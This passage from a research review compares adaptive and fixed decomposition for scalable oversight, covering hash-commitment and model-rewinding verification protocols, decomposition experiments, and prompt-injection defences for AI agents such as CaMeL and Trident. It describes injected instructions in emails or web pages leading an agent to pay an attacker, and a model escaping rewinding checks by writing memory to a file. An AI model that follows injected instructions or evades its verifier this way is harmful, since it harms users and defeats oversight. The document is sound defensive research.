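The cryptographic protocol avoids the factor d. The prover first compresses each entry of its transcript into a short string with a hash function. It then hashes these strings in pairs and repeats this with the results until one string is left, which it sends to the verifier. If there are 2^20 entries, the prover can later reveal any one of them along with 20 intermediate strings, and the verifier can confirm that the entry was there from the start. To change an entry afterwards, the prover would have to find a collision in the hash function.

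Next, the prover uses a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992 to give a short cryptographic proof that the transcript is consistent. Each question must follow from the input and the *recorded* answers to earlier questions, and the recorded answers must lead to the claimed output. The statement being proved doesn't involve the expert, so the number of levels no longer matters.

The verifier only has to find out whether the recorded answers are true. It picks 2/ε entries at random and puts their questions to the expert, all at once if it likes. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance of missing them all is at most

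(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < e^(−2) ≈ 13.5 per cent,

and repeating the protocol reduces it further. At ε = 1 per cent, one run takes 200 questions, whether the program has two levels or a million.

In exchange, the verifier has to assume that the prover cannot find collisions. That assumption is uncomfortable when the prover is an AI system that may be far more capable than its overseers. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, question whether relying on it is prudent while AI is putting cryptographic assumptions under growing scrutiny. They point to the October results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and to a preprint that, assuming those results, gives a subexponential algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, though neither is an attack on hash functions.

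The last row of the table replaces robustness with a restriction on the oracle. If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, the prover can encode all its questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another, and the verifier can compare them at a single random point. A database can serve as such an oracle. For example, the entries 4 and 9 at positions 0 and 1 extend to the polynomial 4 + 5t, which equals 19 at t = 3. A person has no answer to give at t = 3, so this method does not apply to human judgement.

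### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues replaced the hash function with restoring the AI model to an earlier state, which a verifier cannot do to a human witness. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model just after it has settled on its transcript, asks for one symbol of the transcript, then restores the snapshot and asks for another. The model has no memory of the first request, so its second reply cannot depend on it. The model therefore answers as if reading from a document written in advance, much like the separate copies of a debater in cross-examination.

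The model encodes its transcript with an error-correcting code, so the encodings of any two different transcripts differ in many places. The verifier can therefore test whether the whole transcript is consistent by reading a small part of the encoding. It then checks (ln 6)/ε randomly chosen answers with the oracle, which is 180 answers when ε is 1 per cent. A false claim passes these checks with probability at most 1/6. Cheating succeeds with probability at most 1/12 in the consistency test and at most 1/12 in the decoding, so the total risk is at most 1/3 per run. Twenty-six runs reduce it to below one in a trillion.

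The number of levels does not affect the amount of work required, and the guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power. After the verifier reads the program once, its remaining work depends almost entirely on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. The protocol needs robustness only for the input being checked. The July definition requires it for every input, which rules out even the majority vote over payments, because another company might have exactly 5,000 suspicious payments. Under the weaker condition, the verifier needs some reason to believe that the case at hand is not a close one.

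Rewinding works only if the model has no memory outside the snapshot. A model that can write to a file or post on a website could record the first request and read it after the restart. A human expert who remembers the model's earlier questions could also carry information past the restart. The snapshot must also include the model's source of random numbers, or the model could produce a different transcript each time.

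Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier in place of the human expert. Given six pixels of an image and a candidate digit, the classifier reported whether it would guess that digit. It guessed correctly for 59.4 per cent of random six-pixel views. A program consulted it about up to 2^26 (about 67 million) views of one image and took a majority vote. The verifier checked the result with a median of about 76 queries, and this number hardly changed as the views increased from 256 to 67 million. The risk of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

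The number of checks is so low because the votes were not close. The program could typically tolerate errors in 30 to 32 per cent of the answers. If 31 per cent of the recorded answers are false, 77 random checks will miss them all with probability below 2^(−41). If the program could tolerate errors in only 1 per cent of the answers, the same confidence would take 2,828 checks.

The savings in time were smaller. With 256 views, the verifier took about 7,000 times as long as running the program would have. It became faster than the program only beyond about seven million views, and the prover took about 60 times as long as the program on the largest tasks. The protocol might compare better in practice, because the classifier's answers in these tests were already stored in a table. With an oracle that took longer to answer, the number of queries would matter more.

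However, the experiment did not test adaptivity. The program never used one answer to choose the next view, so all its queries were on one level. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the vote equally well without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. They also selected 50 images on which the vote was already fairly robust.

### Adaptive to solve, non-adaptive to check

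When a prover commits to a transcript, the verifier does not have to query the oracle in sequence. Robustness also lets the verifier skip checking some of the answers, but the transcript helps even without it. In the path-following problem with a tree of depth 20, a solver needs 21 adaptive queries or more than two million fixed ones. If a prover writes down the whole path with the bit at each node, the verifier can confirm that every recorded bit leads to the next recorded node, then ask the oracle for all 21 bits in one round. If the oracle's answers match the recorded bits, the path is correct.

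This check needs neither hashing nor rewinding, because the verifier reads the whole transcript. It is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the verifier still makes 21 queries. The same method could save a lot of time with human experts. A chain of 1,000 one-hour judgements would take an expert 1,000 hours, because each question depends on the previous answer. Once a prover has written out the chain, 1,000 experts could check it in an hour.

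In both 2026 papers, the honest prover produces the transcript by querying the oracle as often as the program does. If the oracle is a person, this would defeat the purpose, so an AI system would have to predict the person's answers. Some of its predictions would be wrong, and both protocols reject after a single mismatch. If 1 per cent were wrong, 200 random checks would find a mismatch 87 per cent of the time. A practical version would have to allow some mismatches, which is safe only if the computation can tolerate clearly more errors than an honest model makes.

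The verifier also needs a description of the program that generates the questions. In amplification, a person decides what to ask next, so the transcript would have to include each decision as another human judgement.

### When one answer decides the outcome

Chen and colleagues open with the example of a long contract in which every passage has to be correct. This task is not robust. If one passage in 1,000 is bad, a prover can hide it with one false answer, and 200 random checks will find that answer only 20 per cent of the time. To be robust, the task would need a looser standard, such as requiring only most passages to be correct, which few clients would accept.

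Adaptive questions create a further difficulty, because an early mistake can misdirect every later question. Suppose an audit program first asks which accounting rules apply to a company, then asks 999 questions about whether it followed them. If the prover lies about the rules, its other 999 answers can all be true but concern the wrong rules. According to UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, most computations in practice have at least one point where a mistake "could doom the whole computation". Debate has a similar weakness, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also has to assume stability.

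A verifier who knows which answers are critical can always ask the expert those questions and spot-check the rest. In the audit, this adds one question. The theorems about prover–estimator debate likewise assume that everyone knows where the unstable points are, an assumption UK AISI considers unrealistic for arguments in ordinary language.

Chen and colleagues also suggest making computations robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This does little against a lying prover if every question is critical. Suppose a program has 1,000 critical questions and asks each one 101 times. The prover has to falsify only 51 of the 101,000 answers, all to the same question, so the program tolerates errors in just 0.05 per cent of them. The cryptographic protocol would then need about 4,000 checks, four times the number of original questions.

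None of these protocols can detect the experts' own random mistakes, because they check only that the prover reported the experts' answers faithfully. Repetition is better suited to correcting those mistakes. But UK AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. If most accountants misread the same rule, asking 101 of them will give the same wrong answer as asking one.

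## 2018–2026: experiments with fixed and step-by-step decomposition

A fair test of adaptivity would run the same answerer twice on the same tasks with the same budget, changing only whether the solver sees earlier answers before writing the next question. Hardly any experiments with people or language models do this. Most also change something else, such as how much of the task each worker can see, so a difference in success rates often has several possible causes. Unlike oracles, the answerers also make mistakes and can read only a limited amount at once.

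### Ten minutes at a time

Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. As Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, each player had ten minutes with a shared document and the code so far, then passed both to someone new to the problem. This procedure was fully adaptive, since each player could read everything the earlier ones wrote. In 48 hours of work on 40 problems, the players solved four. Only 25 of the problems reached more than five players, and the organisers did not test their estimate that one person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

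Earlier answers help an adaptive solver only if they are right and it has time to read them. One participant remembered opening ten pages of notes and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line bug survived to the end because it was so hard to find in ten minutes.

Ought (2020) tried the opposite arrangement in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it, and argued for the claim with a tree of sub-claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step of the finished tree, without the review or the other steps. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

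The judges' combined verdict was right for 55 per cent of claims when they saw only the claim, 65 per cent with one level of argument, and 69 per cent with two. But Ought picked the cut-offs for these verdicts after seeing the data, and other cut-offs lowered the two-level figure to 59 or 55 per cent.

Some of the errors came from fixing the tree in advance. One false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, was backed by quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". The review showed that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear. A judge who could have asked their age would probably have caught the mistake, though Ought did not test this.

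### Books cut into pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, until one summary was left. People could rate each step without reading the book. A rating or example for a whole book would have cost over 50 times as much to collect.

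In a test on 40 popular books from 2020, just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and just over 15 per cent scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. They also scored lower than the model's work on any single step, because errors accumulated from one step to the next. For example, the model was given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and it summarised this as a proposal of marriage.

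The division of the text was fixed, but the questions were partly adaptive, because the model also received its summaries of earlier passages, as many as would fit into a context of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Early tests showed that this helped. Wu and colleagues did not compare their division with one chosen by a model. They suggest that a learned division might avoid some of the errors, but not all. If a novel builds up resentment through small details, each detail may be too minor to appear in a chapter summary, however the text is divided.

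### Errors along a chain

EleutherAI, a research group, measured how errors compound when GPT-3 evaluates arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. The model rewrote each expression one step at a time, starting with the innermost brackets. It got 66.4 per cent right with one layer of nesting, 39.5 per cent with two and 17.2 per cent with three. If each layer had added the same independent chance of failure, the last two figures would have been about 44 and 29 per cent, so longer expressions probably made the individual steps harder too. Decomposition still helped a great deal, as GPT-3 got only 15.4, 4.4 and 1.6 per cent right when it had to answer at once.

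A second task used functions defined by two calls to a simpler function, so the top question determined every sub-question. With this static decomposition, accuracy fell from 22.0 to 5.7 to 0.9 per cent as depth increased. The two tasks are too different to show whether a chain or a fixed tree works better, but both contrast with the theory, in which an oracle's hundredth answer is as reliable as its first.

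### Sub-questions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for a model to reason about 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step in ordinary prose. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it asks and answers one sub-question at a time, such as what kind of dog Scooby-Doo is and then how big a Great Dane is, and can always see the original question. In *factored decomposition*, it starts with a list of sub-questions and answers each in a fresh context, without seeing the original question.

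The study also measured *faithfulness*, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. If it does, cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake should often change the answer, and a misleading cue elsewhere in the prompt should have little effect.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with a misleading cue (points) |
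|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6 | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8 | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 |

Factored decomposition was 3.8 points less accurate than the version in a single context, but a fixed list of sub-questions does not explain the gap, because both methods were adaptive. In factored decomposition, sub-questions could refer to one another's answers, and after each batch of answers the model could edit or delete the remaining questions. The main difference was how much context the model had when it answered a sub-question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same model and questions for both methods, but not the same number of calls. Answering in isolation seems to have lowered accuracy somewhat and protected the answers from the misleading cue.

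### Choosing where to divide a solution

*DISC* (Light, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fair test. Its method samples complete solutions to a mathematical or programming problem, keeps the best, and splits it in two. It then samples new continuations to estimate which part has more room for improvement, works on that part, and splits again where necessary. The paper compared this method with others that used steps of a fixed size (one token, one line, or the whole solution).

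Light and colleagues used the same sampling rule for all the methods and compared them at equal numbers of tokens and equal numbers of samples. DISC reduced the error rate by 5.0 per cent on APPS and 10.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench, both programming benchmarks, and by 6.7 per cent on the mathematics benchmark MATH.

This gain can be credited to adaptivity, but only in choosing where to divide a solution and where to draw more samples. DISC does not write sub-questions, so the result is not evidence about adapting their wording. The line-by-line method was already sequential, since each new line continued the best ones so far. DISC also needs a way to score its attempts. For the programming problems it used the benchmark's own tests, but an overseer with an open question would have no comparable way to score answers.

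### Planning first or acting step by step

Most recent comparisons concern AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. An agent can write its whole plan before acting, or choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. ReAct is a common step-by-step design.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four models 40 solvable planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving hospital patients between beds. A single action that broke the rules meant failure. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved:

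| Model | Whole plan, simple prompt | Whole plan, best prompt | Step by step (ReAct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |

Writing the plan first was also much cheaper. Across all the methods tested, an attempt cost an average of $0.007 with a whole plan and $0.031 step by step. With the simple prompt, planning first took one model call and about 1,500 tokens, compared with 25,600 tokens for ReAct.

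Adaptivity cannot have caused the lower scores. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that a step-by-step agent could always fetch the puzzle's description, write a complete plan, and carry it out, just as every truth-table reduction is also a Turing reduction. The agents didn't do this, and they checked the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, although most of their failures came from actions that the state did not allow.

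Adaptivity had little chance to help on these puzzles, because the description contained everything the agent needed and every action had a predictable result. Both sides of the comparison used the same models, puzzles and checking program, but different token budgets. All four models are old and were not trained for long reasoning, so newer ones may behave differently.

A small pilot study in *VReAct* (2026) suggests the opposite. One of the 12 runs that followed a plan produced a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. The planned runs took 43 per cent more steps. In one pair of configurations, adding a planner raised the average number of model calls from 11.8 to 15.2. But the runs came from several versions of the system and were not assigned to the two groups at random, so the size of the gap is not a reliable measure of the effect of planning.

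An agent can also write a plan and remain free to depart from it. *Prefix Executability* (2026) gave a ReAct agent a plan to guide its actions. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed 94 and 69 per cent of tasks on two tool-use benchmarks, the highest or joint-highest final success rate on each. Comparing plan-first agents with step-by-step agents therefore partly measures whether the step-by-step agent plans.

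### Plans written before reading untrusted text

Another reason to fix a plan early is that an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads them may follow them, for example by sending the attacker money. Oracle theory has no counterpart to this risk, because the solver does not treat an oracle's answer as instructions.

A defence called CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. A second model reads that text but, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, cannot influence which actions the program takes or in what order. If the request is to pay a bill stored in a file, the first model can write a program that reads the file and then pays the amount it gives. These steps are still adaptive by the strict definition, because the payment depends on the file's contents. But the program fixes the possible actions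 and the conditions for taking them, so it cannot respond to an unforeseen need.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of useful work on the AgentDojo benchmark "comparatively modest". But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. They built 60 tasks that all do, with obstacles such as a checkout page that requires the user to log in first, and found that CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness.

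*Trident* (2026) measures the loss. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, an undefended agent completed 82.5 per cent of AgentDojo tasks and CaMeL completed 42.3 per cent. On a new benchmark, ReplanInject, where part of the plan depends on untrusted text in 43 of 45 tasks, the undefended agent completed about 86 per cent and CaMeL 7.4 per cent. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only about half as many tasks as the undefended agent on the first benchmark and less than a tenth as many on the second. It also cost more per run, at $0.034 against $0.012 on AgentDojo and $0.063 against $0.013 on ReplanInject.

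The fixed plan cannot account for all of this loss. Even by the broader count in *Trident*, only 20 AgentDojo tasks depend on what the agent reads. Failing all 20 would explain a drop of about 21 percentage points, but CaMeL's drop was 40. In 22 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, the action is named in advance and only a condition or choice depends on the text, such as whether a venue is confirmed. A program with branches could handle many of these, yet CaMeL completed only about three of the 45. CaMeL also blocks actions that depend on untrusted data, and a single blocked action ends the run. *Trident* did not test a fixed plan without this rule, so it is unknown how much of the loss came from the plan and how much from the rule.

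### How many branches a plan needs

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how far branches can replace replanning for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner, without access to the screen, writes one program that covers the situations it predicts, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of the code never ran. This is flattening in practice, except that the planner leaves out branches it predicts are unlikely to be needed.

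The method achieved up to 57 per cent of the performance of a frontier model that looks at the screen before every action. For that figure, a task counted as solved if any of five plans worked. On the same 109 tasks, the first plan worked only 28 per cent of the time.

Foerster and colleagues also tried a design that calls the planner again at every step but still hides the contents of the screen from it. Of 60 tasks, the single program solved 25 at the first attempt and 39 within five attempts, while repeated planning solved 20 and 40. The single program used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and repeated planning used 29.6 times as many. Extra rounds have little value if the solver cannot read the answers. In *Trident*, FIDES, a defence of the same type, completed only 4.4 per cent of ReplanInject tasks with GPT-4.1, although it also plans one step at a time.

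Computer screens may be unusually predictable. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that branching plans are not a complete solution. Its example is software repair, where each fix changes the next failure, so the planner would have to foresee errors that do not exist until it has chosen a fix.

### Rationing what the planner learns

*Trident* proposes a defence that lets the planner adapt but limits how much information reaches it from untrusted text. The planner can send questions about the text to a separate model, and receives only answers from a short list fixed beforehand, such as yes or no. The system counts the bits in these answers and in other signals, such as a refused action. If the total is at most k bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^k courses of action, by the same counting argument as in the flattening bound.

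The typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of answers, depending on the model. That allows for half a million to 67 million different sets of answers, which is far too many to plan for one by one, though many would lead to the same actions.

With GPT-4.1, the three systems compare as follows when under attack:

| | No defence | CaMeL | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 56.9% | 46.4% | 64.0% |
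| ReplanInject tasks completed | 20.2% | 9.8% | 54.2% |
| ReplanInject attacks that succeeded | 68.1% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Cost per AgentDojo run | $0.012 | $0.034 | $0.119 |

The models and tasks were the same, but Trident could also ask the user to approve actions that its rules did not allow, and the experimenters granted every request. With at most one approval per run, it completed 48.1 per cent of the ReplanInject tasks. Its lead over CaMeL therefore comes from replanning, different rules and human help. If the user had refused every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on ReplanInject would have succeeded.

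Another approach leaves the agent free to replan and trains it to ignore injected instructions. *SecPO* (2026) reports that a model trained this way completed 43 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks when nobody was attacking it, the same number as without the training. In one task, it had to check the rating of newly bought running shoes and buy another pair for under $100 if the rating was below 4.0. It found a rating of 3.2 and bought a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49.
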